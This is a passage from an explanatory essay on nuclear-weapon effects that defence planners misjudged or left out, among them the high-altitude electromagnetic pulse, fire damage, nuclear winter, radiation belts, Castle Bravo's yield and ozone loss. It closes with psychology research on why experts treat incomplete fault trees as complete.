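The Soviet Union ran its own high-altitude tests over land. Two 1.2-kiloton weapons in 1961 apparently had little effect on local equipment, according to The Space Review's *The EMP threat*, an analysis that is sceptical of some alarming claims. Three explosions of about 300 kilotons followed in October and November 1962. The first, known in the West as Test 184, occurred at an altitude of 290 kilometres and damaged overhead power and telephone lines. Some diesel generators also broke down, reportedly some time later, when their winding insulation failed.

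The fast part of this pulse, E1, peaked at only 5,000 to 10,000 volts per metre. Most of the damage seems to have come from the slow part, E3, which drives current through long conductors. Hawaii had no lines nearly as long as those of a continental grid, so the survival of its power system is weak evidence about how E3 would affect such a grid.

Western engineers learned the details late. Carl Baum, who had spent his career designing equipment for US pulse tests, recalls in *Reminiscences of High-Power Electromagnetics* (2007) that Russian scientists published an account of the failures in 1998. Rabinowitz had not heard of the failures in 1987, 25 years after they happened. He wrote that year that there were no reports of power or communication failures from the Soviet tests, and counted that as evidence against the threat.

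### Longmire's explanation

In 1963 Longmire was giving lectures on the pulse at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. Malik showed him recordings from Kingfish and Bluegill, two later explosions in the 1962 series that had not overwhelmed the instruments. The pulses lasted about a microsecond, which was hard to explain. Gamma rays from a high-altitude explosion strike a layer of air hundreds of kilometres wide, and signals from different parts of it should reach an observer at different times. The pulse should therefore have been weak and spread over as much as several milliseconds.

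Longmire noticed that a microsecond was comparable to the time a fast electron takes to circle in the Earth's magnetic field. "Within a few hours, I knew the answer," he writes in the memoir. The pulse came from the sideways current that the electrons produce as they turn, because the signals from that current arrive together instead of spread out over time.

Emanuelson describes strong disagreement among physicists at Los Alamos that lasted a few days, followed by months of scepticism elsewhere. The memoir he cites as his source describes a milder dispute, in which the objectors were Latter and Karzas from RAND. They had missed the lecture in which Longmire set out the idea and heard only the second one, with the numbers. They "objected strongly" to such a short pulse, thought about it overnight, and agreed. They later derived the result by a different mathematical method and became the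 theory's main defenders. The lasting opposition came from people outside this small group, some of whom suspected an "EMP mafia" of using the phenomenon for its own advantage.

The open literature was confused at this point. *How Radio Can Plot High-Altitude Nuclear Blasts*, soon published in the American trade journal *Electronics*, described radio recordings of all five explosions and explained the main part of the signal with a theory of hydrodynamic waves. Outsiders could read about measurements of the pulse, but the correct explanation of its fast part was still in classified lecture notes.

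### Testing without explosions

By the time anyone understood the pulse, there was almost no chance left to measure it. The last American atmospheric explosion took place in 1962, and the test ban treaty of 1963 ruled out more. Researchers had instrumented the whole 1962 series without the right theory. According to Longmire, even the fairly good recordings from Kingfish and Bluegill did not fully capture how fast the pulse rose. After the treaty, nobody could repeat the measurements with faster instruments. Longmire and his colleagues did compare the theory with those two recordings, so Frankel and colleagues put it a little too strongly when they write that the treaty prevented empirical validation of the theory.

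The military built simulators instead. In 1964 Baum and others at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory began converting ALECS, a facility intended for calibrating instruments, into one that could expose a whole missile to an artificial pulse. A larger simulator, ARES, followed for strategic missiles. The military built ATLAS I for bombers. It was about 400 metres long, with a wooden trestle that held the aircraft out over a dry valley so that the ground would not distort the field. The Navy towed a simulator out to sea on a barge to test ships. Underground nuclear tests helped researchers study the physics near an explosion, but they could not reproduce the geometry of a high-altitude one.

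These tests found weaknesses that engineers then corrected, though Baum says he cannot discuss real cases. But Longmire writes that hardening Minuteman took many years and that whether the system "was ever actually made hard is not known with certainty". A simulator can show that equipment survives a particular artificial pulse, but not that a nuclear explosion would produce the same pulse.

Secrecy kept most of this from civilian engineers. Pfeffer reports that open publications were rare from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, after specialists saw how an attacker might use the pulse. One exception was Malik's warning, in Hoerlin's 1976 review, that transistor electronics would be more susceptible than the vacuum-tube equipment of 1962. More became public in 1978, when Baum organised the first open conference on the subject and two engineering journals printed the same special issue on it.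 Baum and his colleagues regarded the technology as mainly defensive and wanted the Soviet Union to know that American forces had protection. In 1981 William Broad introduced the problem to scientists in general with three articles in *Science*.

### The dispute over the power grid

Broad's articles also drew responses from sceptics. Rabinowitz, of the American electricity industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argued that a single explosion could not black out the country. Several studies supported him. A Sandia report for the US nuclear regulator in 1983 found no substantial threat to nuclear power plants. A telecommunications industry task force concluded in 1985 that large parts of the public telephone network would survive.

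His main physical argument was about energy. Reports often described a field of 50,000 volts per metre from coast to coast. Over the first microsecond, such a pulse delivers about 0.89 joules to each square metre, so over the 14 million square kilometres within view of a 400-kilometre explosion it would deliver

0.89 × 1.4×10¹³ ≈ 1.2×10¹³ joules

Rabinowitz estimated that the gamma rays heading towards the Earth carry only about 2×10¹² joules. By that estimate, the pulse would contain six times more energy than the gamma rays that produce it.

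This rules out a uniform field of 50,000 volts per metre. It is weaker evidence against the calculations of Longmire and his colleagues, in which the field reaches that strength only in part of the area. Rabinowitz also assumed that gamma rays carry 0.1 per cent of a weapon's energy, while Longmire's example uses 0.3 per cent. With a generous allowance for a more powerful or more efficient weapon, Rabinowitz's table gives up to 10,000 volts per metre at 1,440 kilometres. In his formula, the field is inversely proportional to distance, so the same allowance gives about 36,000 directly below the explosion. His standard assumptions give less than a third of those values. Emanuelson's 5,600 for Honolulu falls between Rabinowitz's two estimates for that distance, so the disagreement is mainly about the field at places closer to the explosion than Hawaii.

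Rabinowitz also doubted that the electrons could radiate enough power. A pulse of 50,000 volts per metre would need about 3×10⁻⁷ watts from each electron, whereas one fast electron circling alone radiates about 4×10⁻²² watts. He thought it highly unlikely that electrons in an uncontrolled explosion would act together well enough to make up the difference. But electrons moving in step radiate far more than the same number moving at random, and the thin shell of gamma rays sets them in motion in the right order. The sum over individual electrons that Longmire published in 1986 supports the standard theory on this point.

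The comparison with lightning is more persuasive for power lines. Rabinowitz cites a stroke that put five million volts on an Arkansas line within two microseconds, without calamity, and power engineers already protect lines against such surges. But the pulse reaches thousands of lines and their control equipment almost at once, whereas lightning strikes in one place. Rabinowitz thought that compact control equipment would pick up little of the pulse, while the analysis in The Space Review concludes that the fast pulse (E1) could disrupt or destroy modern electronic controls. The analysis treats the effect on transformers and turbines as uncertain, but advises assuming substantial damage where E1 from a large weapon is strongest.

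Both camps had a stake in the dispute. Rabinowitz's employer served companies that would have had to pay for hardening, and Longmire had helped found a firm that did research on the pulse for the government. Longmire noted the suspicion that specialists exaggerated the threat to keep their jobs, and replied that belittling it had also become an occupation for some people.

Part of the remaining dispute is about who might attack. According to an analysis in The Space Review, a large weapon could do widespread damage, but a new nuclear state or a terrorist group probably could not. A crude one-kiloton weapon would have to explode at an altitude of about 40 kilometres to produce its strongest fast pulse on the ground. The destructive field would reach perhaps 400 kilometres in each direction, and E3 would be weak. Blackouts might spread further, but operators could restart equipment outside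 the damaged region. The argument assumes that such attackers could deliver only about one kiloton.

### From neglect to the EMP Commission

Military interest fell sharply after the Cold War. In the mid-1990s, Longmire writes, the official in charge of the Pentagon's pulse research ended all work on computer codes and issued a standard pulse for every programme to use. This was reasonable for the fast pulse, which physicists understood well enough, but they had only crude models of E3, and in 2004 Longmire still knew of no adequate code for it. A fixed standard also tends to hide such gaps, because a designer who meets it has no reason to ask how reliable its numbers are. Meanwhile the armed forces were buying more commercial electronics, whose components were becoming smaller and more vulnerable.

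In 2001 Congress set up a commission to assess the threat to military forces and civilian infrastructure. Its chairman was William Graham, who as an Air Force lieutenant in the 1960s had persuaded Baum to work on simulators. The commission issued a report in 2004 and its final one in January 2009. It warned that damage to the electricity system could last for years and lead to many deaths as other services failed. The Space Review criticizes the public documents for not stating how strong a pulse the commission used in its equipment tests, which makes the results hard to apply to any particular weapon.

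The Pentagon accepted the commission's substantive recommendations. Frankel and colleagues report that the Pentagon resumed testing major systems, appointed an official for the subject and revived a programme for certifying hardened equipment. But they found "scant evidence" that, as of 2015, the Department of Homeland Security had taken concrete action to protect civilian infrastructure.

### Did planners overlook the pulse for decades?

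Fermi had predicted the pulse, so nobody overlooked its existence. Weapons scientists did miss the strength and reach of the pulse from a high-altitude explosion. They had contrary evidence for five years, from Yucca in 1958 until Longmire explained the effect in 1963. The delay is eighteen years if counted from Trinity, but the United States exploded no weapons at high altitude before 1955. The explanation required no new physics. Longmire worked it out within a few hours of seeing the recordings, which were already months old. He and Malik both worked at Los Alamos.

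Designers of military systems were slower to see the danger of the ordinary pulse. Their colleagues on the test ranges had been replacing burnt-out equipment since 1945, but the Minuteman committee asked only in 1960 what the same effect might do to a missile force. The armed forces then took the danger seriously for three decades, neglected it for about a decade, and then took it up again.

"Decades" is accurate for the protection of civilian infrastructure, because almost forty years passed between the failed streetlights and the commission of 2001. For roughly the first half of that time, most utility engineers had little chance to learn about the danger because of secrecy. After 1981 they could read about it in *Science*, and the electricity industry did examine the problem and judge it small. That judgement may have been wrong, but the industry had by then considered the failure mode.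 The officials responsible for civilian protection had less excuse, because their own government had been hardening its missiles since the 1960s.

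## Which other effects did defence planners miss or leave out?

Only a handful of nuclear tests produced the high-altitude pulse, so scientists had few chances to notice it, but fire was obvious from the start. A firestorm at Hiroshima burned for several hours and destroyed 4.5 square miles of the city. According to Frankel and colleagues, most of the deaths there and at Nagasaki were from burns, although nobody knows how many were caused by the fires and how many by the initial burst of radiation. Yet for more than fifty years, the officers who wrote American war plans calculated damage as if only blast destroyed targets.

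### Fire and the war plans

Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that the fires most likely to spread after a nuclear explosion begin indoors, where heat from the explosion comes through the windows and ignites beds and armchairs. The furniture has to burn vigorously for 10 to 20 minutes before the room or house catches fire. The blast wave arrives well before then and blows out some of the flames, but it also starts new fires by breaking gas lines and damaging stoves. If enough fires burn at once over a large area, the rising hot air draws in winds from every side, and the separate fires become a firestorm, or mass fire.

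In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden asked why planners left out fire damage. Burr (2004) published declassified documents relevant to her argument in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers" for predicting how well different structures would withstand blast, which tests helped them refine. Before a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not interfere with their measurements as the blast destroyed it.

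Several insiders objected to counting only blast. Analysts at the RAND Corporation warned in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and their briefing reached President Truman. In 1957 Captain John Morse of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that a Pentagon study had found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the weapons' effects. He added that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

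The objections reached the top of the government in 1960, when a new joint staff drew up the first unified plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that there would certainly be many firestorms. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the planners had measured only blast damage. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates suspected that this inflated the number of weapons they asked for. The staff replied in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and continued to count only blast damage.

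In 1983, in work for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Brode's group spent the 1980s developing a method that would cover both, but the planning staff ended the research in the early 1990s. The staff's deputy director, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, thought fire was unpredictable and not worth measuring. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. Some official interest continued after that. A catalogue at the Nautilus Institute lists an 83-page guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000.

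Eden attributes the omission to what she calls an organisational frame, which covers "what counts as problems, how problems are represented" and which solutions are permitted, in a definition quoted by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes. Air Force planners had learned in the Second World War to think of bombing as knocking down particular structures, so they hired structural engineers, who designed blast tests. The tests made blast more predictable, which gave the planners another reason to rely on it. Nobody made a similar investment in fire. In a letter to Physics Today (2005), Brode, who had spent the first decades of his career on blast, agreed that the first targeting plans might have looked different if somebody had.

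Self-interest explains little about why planners left out fire, because it could have led them either way. Eden (2004) points out in *City on Fire* that ignoring fire allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed, but Frankel and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, since a planner who counts fire can claim that each weapon does more. In a letter to Physics Today, Eden rejects the idea that organisational interests explain the omission. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), she adds that she found no sign that planners avoided the subject out of horror or fear of public opinion.

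### Could anyone have predicted the fires?

The physicist Peter Zimmerman thinks the planners had a better reason. In *Whole World on Fire*, a review with the same title as Eden's book, Zimmerman (2005) argues that no reliable method for calculating mass fires existed before the 1980s, and that until the 1970s weapons were too precious to assign based on a guess. He misstated the yields and burst heights in Eden's opening example, and later apologised, but his point about timing does not depend on them. His argument is a fair defence of the planners of 1950, but a weaker one of those of 1992, who had Brode's method and rejected it. However, Frankel and colleagues report that the military judged all its attempts at a fire model to be failures.

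The technical dispute is largely about scale. Those who consider fire unpredictable follow it as it spreads from one place to the next. Its path depends on street width, wind and building materials, and a small change can stop the fire or let it through. Brode and Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, look at a whole district together. They argue that a large weapon starts so many fires at once that they hardly need to spread, and that the combined heat produces its own wind. Eden found this persuasive for high-yield weapons exploded in or near cities in most kinds of weather. She admits that she treated the science as settled while others were still disputing it, and that physical evidence might yet prove her side wrong.

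The evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki has not settled the matter. The planners of 1961 argued that Nagasaki had no firestorm, while Postol maintains that it had one and that the city's sloping valley acted as a fireplace and chimney. The damage at Hiroshima is also disputed. Zimmerman says that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did, but Frankel and colleagues say that fire damage extended well beyond the area of damaging blast. They may differ partly because they use different thresholds for how badly blast must damage a building before it counts.

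Estimates of what planners missed also vary widely. Eden's "very conservative" estimate is that mass fire doubles the damage from a modern weapon. Burr cites a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency in which fire damage reached two to five times as far as blast damage. That would mean 4 to 25 times the area, since area grows with the square of the radius. If fire doubles the damage, a planner would need roughly half as many weapons to destroy a city, but just as many to destroy buried missile silos or runways, which do not burn.

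Fire damage is uncertain, so it calls for a wide range of estimates, but the planners in effect counted it as zero. That makes sense for an officer who must be sure of destroying a particular factory, because any fire only adds to the blast damage. It is a poor basis for deciding how many weapons the country needs or estimating how many people an attack would kill, the two uses that troubled Gates and Kistiakowsky.

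### Smoke and the climate

Planners who ignored the fires had no reason to think about the smoke, and scientists outside the military missed it too. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a nuclear war, including dust in the upper atmosphere, but did not consider smoke from burning cities and forests.

In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article in the Swedish journal *Ambio* estimating how much sunlight the smoke from fires in a nuclear war would block. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) summarises their figures. They considered wars of 5,750 and 10,000 megatons that set off two months of wildfires, and estimated that 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles would spread over half of the northern hemisphere. The sunlight reaching the ground at noon in summer would fall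 by a factor of between 2 and 150.

Direct sunlight weakens exponentially as it passes through smoke:

I = I₀ e^(−τ)

Here I₀ is the sunlight above the smoke, I is the sunlight that gets through, and τ is the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the smoke blocks light. Crutzen and Birks's range corresponds to optical depths from 0.7 to 5. At an optical depth of 3, only 5 per cent of the direct light gets through. Doubling the smoke then blocks most of that 5 per cent, but the surface is already dark, so this makes little difference. Cooling therefore does not grow in proportion to the smoke, and a smaller war can do much of the damage of a larger one.

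In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS) added burning cities and calculated the change in temperature. They named the result nuclear winter. Their scenarios ranged from 100 to 25,000 megatons. The baseline war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, a little over half from cities and suburbs and about a third from wildfires. They assumed about 5 per cent of the smoke would enter the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out.

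In the model's baseline case, land temperatures fell by about 35 °C to a minimum of −23 °C. The model was a single column of air over land, with no ocean to supply heat, and they estimated that the true drop in the middle of a continent would be about 30 per cent smaller. Most of their scenarios kept the land below freezing for months, including an attack of only 100 megatons aimed entirely at cities. They concluded that the cooling depended more on what burned than on the total explosive power.

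Critics attacked almost every step. Frankel and colleagues report that the main complaints included that the model neglected clouds and poorly represented how soot particles stick together and wash out in rain. The model also used single average values for processes that vary greatly from place to place. Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that nobody knew enough to tell whether the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. The amount of fuel was a particular problem. Small, who had worked with Brode on fire damage, and a colleague calculated in 1985 that explosions over rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less than earlier studies had assumed. Other scientists then raised that estimate about tenfold. Even without wildfires, the TTAPS baseline would still have included about 150 million tonnes of smoke.

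Larger studies moderated the result but did not overturn it. In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated that a baseline war of 6,500 megatons would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 million across all its scenarios. The modelled cooling was 10 to 20 °C, with the lowest temperatures 10 to 25 days after the war. Most officials lost interest after the Cold War ended and the arsenals shrank.

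### The argument since 2007

In 2007, some of the same scientists studied a much smaller war. Toon and colleagues assumed that two countries would each suffer fifty explosions of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, in their most crowded cities. Each explosion would burn 13 square kilometres containing 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. Alan Robock and colleagues put five million tonnes of the resulting soot into the upper air of a climate model. In the model, average global temperature fell by 1.25 °C and rainfall by about 10 per cent, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years.

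Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged this in 2018. They simulated the fire itself, using fuel quantities from a generic American suburb, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on climate was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Nearly the whole dispute between the two groups is about how much soot would rise above the weather, where their estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. They disagree much less about how the climate would respond. When Reisner's group put five million tonnes of soot directly into the stratosphere, their model showed cooling of up to 2 °C, more than Robock's. The National Academies compared many such simulations and found that, in the second year, each million tonnes of soot reduces the sunlight at the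 ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. At that rate, five million tonnes would remove about 13.5 watts per square metre, and Reisner's 0.22 million about 0.6.

More fuel makes a hotter fire, which sends its smoke higher. Toon's side objected that a suburb does not represent a crowded Asian city well and that the Los Alamos model did not produce a firestorm. Reisner's group responded in 2019 with a simulation that did produce one, using 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre. At Toon's 11 tonnes per person, that corresponds to about 66,000 people per square kilometre. Some districts are that crowded, but few whole cities are. A careful survey of the fuel in real city centres would do more to narrow the dispute than another climate model.

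Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would stay up. The amount in the stratosphere falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in two to three years in one model used at Livermore, and in about eight years in another model. After five years, between 8 and 19 per cent of the soot would remain in the first model and 54 per cent in the second. How long it stays up depends partly on what the smoke is made of. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which carries the soot higher. Australian wildfires in 2020 put about a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, but only some 2.5 per cent of it was black soot, and most of the plume stayed below 22 kilometres. If burning cities produce similar smoke, models that assume pure soot overestimate how long it stays up. City fires may well burn differently, though, and the organic particles in smoke also block light.

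In June 2025 the National Academies published the study that Congress had requested in a 2021 defence act. The committee did no modelling of its own. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions, and criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals when about half was more likely. It found that the fires and their emissions were among the greatest sources of uncertainty, and called for organised comparisons in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done.

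In the same study, the committee concluded that models of urban fire still lack the detail to predict how flames would start and spread, and that the blast wave's effect on the flames is poorly understood. These findings make it harder to accept Brode's 1983 claim that fire is as predictable as blast, but they do not support leaving fire out.

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) argues that university scientists and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while the laboratories that design American weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes striking first, which would make less sense if the smoke also caused famine in the attacker's country. He concedes that the scientists who first raised the alarm were not politically neutral either. Researchers' affiliations are a reason to check their assumptions, but they don't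 show whether those assumptions are wrong. Reisner's group stated the fuel load their result depends on, so others can check it. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

Few researchers dispute that several million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. It remains uncertain whether a war would put that much there, how many years it would stay, and how badly harvests and food trade would suffer.

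### Two surprises from the tests

Starfish Prime, the 1962 explosion whose pulse put out streetlights in Honolulu, also damaged satellites, an effect that took months to appear. Its radioactive debris gave off electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in belts around the planet. Satellites that crossed the belts absorbed a little more radiation on every orbit. Telstar 1, the American satellite that first relayed television across the Atlantic, failed after a few months. Frankel and colleagues write that every publicly acknowledged satellite eventually failed from the radiation, though the usual count is about a third of those in low orbits. The extra electrons lasted into the early 1970s.

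Physicists knew the mechanism behind this hazard four years before Starfish Prime, so the description "unanticipated" needs some qualification. In 1958 the United States had exploded three small weapons above the South Atlantic, in a series called Argus, to find out whether the magnetic field would trap their electrons, and it did. Starfish Prime was about 800 times as powerful as one of those weapons. Physicists misjudged how strong the new belts would be, how long they would last and what they would do to satellites.

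The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 went wrong because of a nuclear reaction that its designers had not counted. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, when a neutron strikes it:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

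The tritium then fuses with the deuterium and releases most of the fusion energy. The designers expected the other 60 per cent, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But a sufficiently fast neutron splits that as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This also makes tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fusion between deuterium and tritium produces neutrons with about five times the energy needed, so once the fuel began to burn, the supposedly inert lithium burned too. The Los Alamos group that had measured lithium's reactions had missed this one. The designers were trying to predict the yield, but they left out one of the reactions that determined it.

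The surface explosion drew up a huge quantity of pulverised coral, which fell to the east as radioactive ash. It reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, American servicemen on Rongerik, and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. The high yield made the fallout worse, but so did the wind and the planners' reliance on too small a danger zone. The planners had already had one warning about contamination in 1946, when an underwater test at Bikini threw up a column of water that collapsed into a radioactive mist 900 feet high. The mist coated almost every ship in the test fleet, and the Navy had not prepared to clean them.

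### Ozone: a fear that the test data did not confirm

Defence planners also overlooked damage to the ozone layer, though it turned out to be less serious than people feared. In the early 1970s, opponents of a planned American supersonic airliner argued that nitrogen oxides in its exhaust would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists then realised that a nuclear fireball also makes nitrogen oxides. According to Frankel and colleagues, nobody at the Defense Department had thought of this. By 1982 the writer Jonathan Schell was describing a nuclear war that might end human life by destroying the ozone.

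A study published in 1973 found no loss of ozone during the peak years of atmospheric nuclear testing, and another in 1976 found no significant loss from large Soviet and Chinese explosions. As arsenals shrank and warheads became smaller, officials stopped worrying about ozone loss.

The null result from the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 could rule out a much stronger effect on ozone than the National Research Council estimated in 1985, but not the estimated effect itself. The Council estimated that a war of 6,500 megatons would destroy about 17 per cent of the world's ozone within a year. The tests came to very roughly 300 megatons. If the loss is proportional to yield, they would have destroyed less than 1 per cent, which is easy to miss among natural variations.

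They also gave no information about smoke, because nobody was burning cities. In recent models, smoke causes most of the ozone loss by heating the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that five million tonnes of soot would remove about 25 per cent of the world's ozone, and 150 million tonnes as much as 75 per cent. Smoke from the Australian fires appears to have destroyed 3 to 5 per cent of the ozone over southern middle latitudes, partly through reactions on the surface of organic particles. According to the National Academies, no study of nuclear war had yet included these reactions.

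### A volcano and a solar storm

In 1982 a British Airways 747 flying at night from Kuala Lumpur to Perth entered a cloud of ash from Mount Galunggung, a volcano in Indonesia. All four engines stopped. The aircraft glided for about a quarter of an hour before the crew could restart enough of them to land at Jakarta. The ash had scoured the windscreens opaque. Inspectors found that it had also worn away the compressor blades, then melted inside the engines and formed a glassy layer on the turbine parts.

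The volcano had thrown up about as much material as a ground-level nuclear explosion of several tens of megatons. The Defense Nuclear Agency saw the connection and warned Strategic Air Command, whose bombers were to fly into the Soviet Union through the dust of earlier missile strikes. Several years of engine tests and new operating procedures followed. Military scientists had studied such dust clouds for years because they could damage incoming warheads, but had not considered the danger to bombers until the airliner incident.

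The US Navy had a similar surprise in August 1972. That spring its aircraft had dropped thousands of mines off North Vietnam, many of them bombs fitted with magnetic sensors. A steel ship disturbs the magnetic field around it, and the sensor fires the mine when the field changes in the right way. On 4 August, aircrews saw some two dozen mines near Hon La explode within about thirty seconds, with no ships nearby. One of the fastest solar eruptions ever recorded had just reached the Earth, less than fifteen hours after leaving the Sun, and had disturbed the planet's magnetic field.

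Navy investigators consulted solar scientists in Colorado and concluded that the storm had almost certainly set off the mines. People had known since the nineteenth century that solar storms disturb compasses, and magnetic mines also respond to changes in the magnetic field, but the Navy had not established whether a storm could be strong enough to fire one. The Navy hurried to replace the sensors with types that needed a second signal besides the magnetic one. Few people outside the Navy knew the story until 2018, when the space scientist Delores Knipp and colleagues drew attention to the declassified documents.

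The table compares these cases with the high-altitude pulse. None is of the kind in which planners listed a hazard but wrongly judged it unlikely. Some fit more than one of the other three kinds, because planners knew about an effect but not about the mechanism that made it large.

| Effect | When it could have been known | When it was recognised | Who recognised it | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
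| High-altitude pulse | 1958, from the Yucca recording | 1962–63 | Longmire, from Malik's recordings | Size misjudged, because of a mechanism nobody had thought of |
| Fire damage | 1945, from Hiroshima | 1952 as a danger; 1983 as something to calculate | RAND analysts; Brode and Small | Known to specialists but left out |
| Nuclear winter | Probably by the 1960s, from city fires and volcanic cooling | 1982–83 | Crutzen and Birks; TTAPS | Not thought of; size still disputed |
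| Artificial radiation belts | 1958, from the Argus tests | 1962, as satellites failed | Satellite operators and physicists | Size misjudged |
| Castle Bravo yield and fallout | Before the test, from better measurements of lithium-7 | March 1954 | Los Alamos scientists, from the test itself | Size misjudged, because of a reaction nobody had counted |
| Ozone depletion | About 1970, from new work on nitrogen oxides | Early to mid-1970s | Civilian atmospheric scientists | Not thought of by defence scientists; size still uncertain |
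| Dust in jet engines | Once bombers were to follow missile strikes | 1982 | Defense Nuclear Agency, after the airliner's escape | Not thought of |
| Solar storms and magnetic mines | Before the mines entered service | August 1972 | Navy investigators and solar scientists | Known to specialists but left out |

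## Why do experts take a partial list for a complete one?

The officers who left fire out of American war plans knew they were doing it, but more often people who rely on an incomplete list do not notice that anything is missing. In 1978, three psychologists reproduced this mistake on a small scale in the laboratory, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start.

### The car that would not start

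Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students a fault tree with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

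A student who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table gives the average answers in per cent from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). It includes a later group of professional mechanics.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
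|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |
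| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree had a combined share of 39 per cent in the full tree. The students assigned only about 6 of those 39 points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the listed causes, mostly the battery and the fuel system.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and dealt with the subject every working day. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which is a little harsh, because on the same tree the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to the last branch and the students moved 16 per cent. But the mechanics still left out more than half of the missing share.

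A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is the more serious error for safety work because it lowers the estimate of total risk. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. An analyst who divides familiar hazards finely and groups the rest together may therefore make the other hazards seem less important.

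### The dispute over the cause

The students' answers may have been more sensible than they look. In 1988 the psychologists Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that the branches overlapped. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable and finds no branch for the starting system might reasonably count it under "battery". The battery's share then grows because the category covers more, even though the student has forgotten nothing. It is also reasonable to assume that whoever drew a diagram included the main causes.

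Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested both explanations against a third, availability, the tendency to judge things likely when they come easily to mind. They varied how credible the source of the tree seemed. In separate tasks, people listed causes of the fault from memory and sorted causes into categories. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguous categories could add to the problem.

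As a fourth explanation, Fox and Clemen (2005) argued in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people first assign equal probability to every listed category, then adjust too little for what they know. People's estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen's experiments showed this effect in situations that the earlier explanations could not fully account for.

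Partition dependence cannot fully explain the car experiment either. People who knew nothing about cars and split their answers evenly would give 57 per cent to four of the seven branches, but 25 per cent to "all other problems" when it replaced those four in the shorter list. Even splitting can therefore produce a gap of at most 32 points. The students' gaps were 33 and 38 points, although they plainly did not split their answers evenly. Something else must have made "all other problems" look small, though the exact gaps are uncertain because each group had fewer than thirty people.

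Ding and Feldman (2025) retested partition dependence, though not with the car, by repeating several experiments from 2003 with 603 American participants. Peer Community In, a platform where researchers review one another's studies, judged the replication successful overall by criteria set in advance. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed because some of the effects were weaker than in the original. The effect seems real but smaller than people first thought.

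### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account that covers the car experiment. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

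P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

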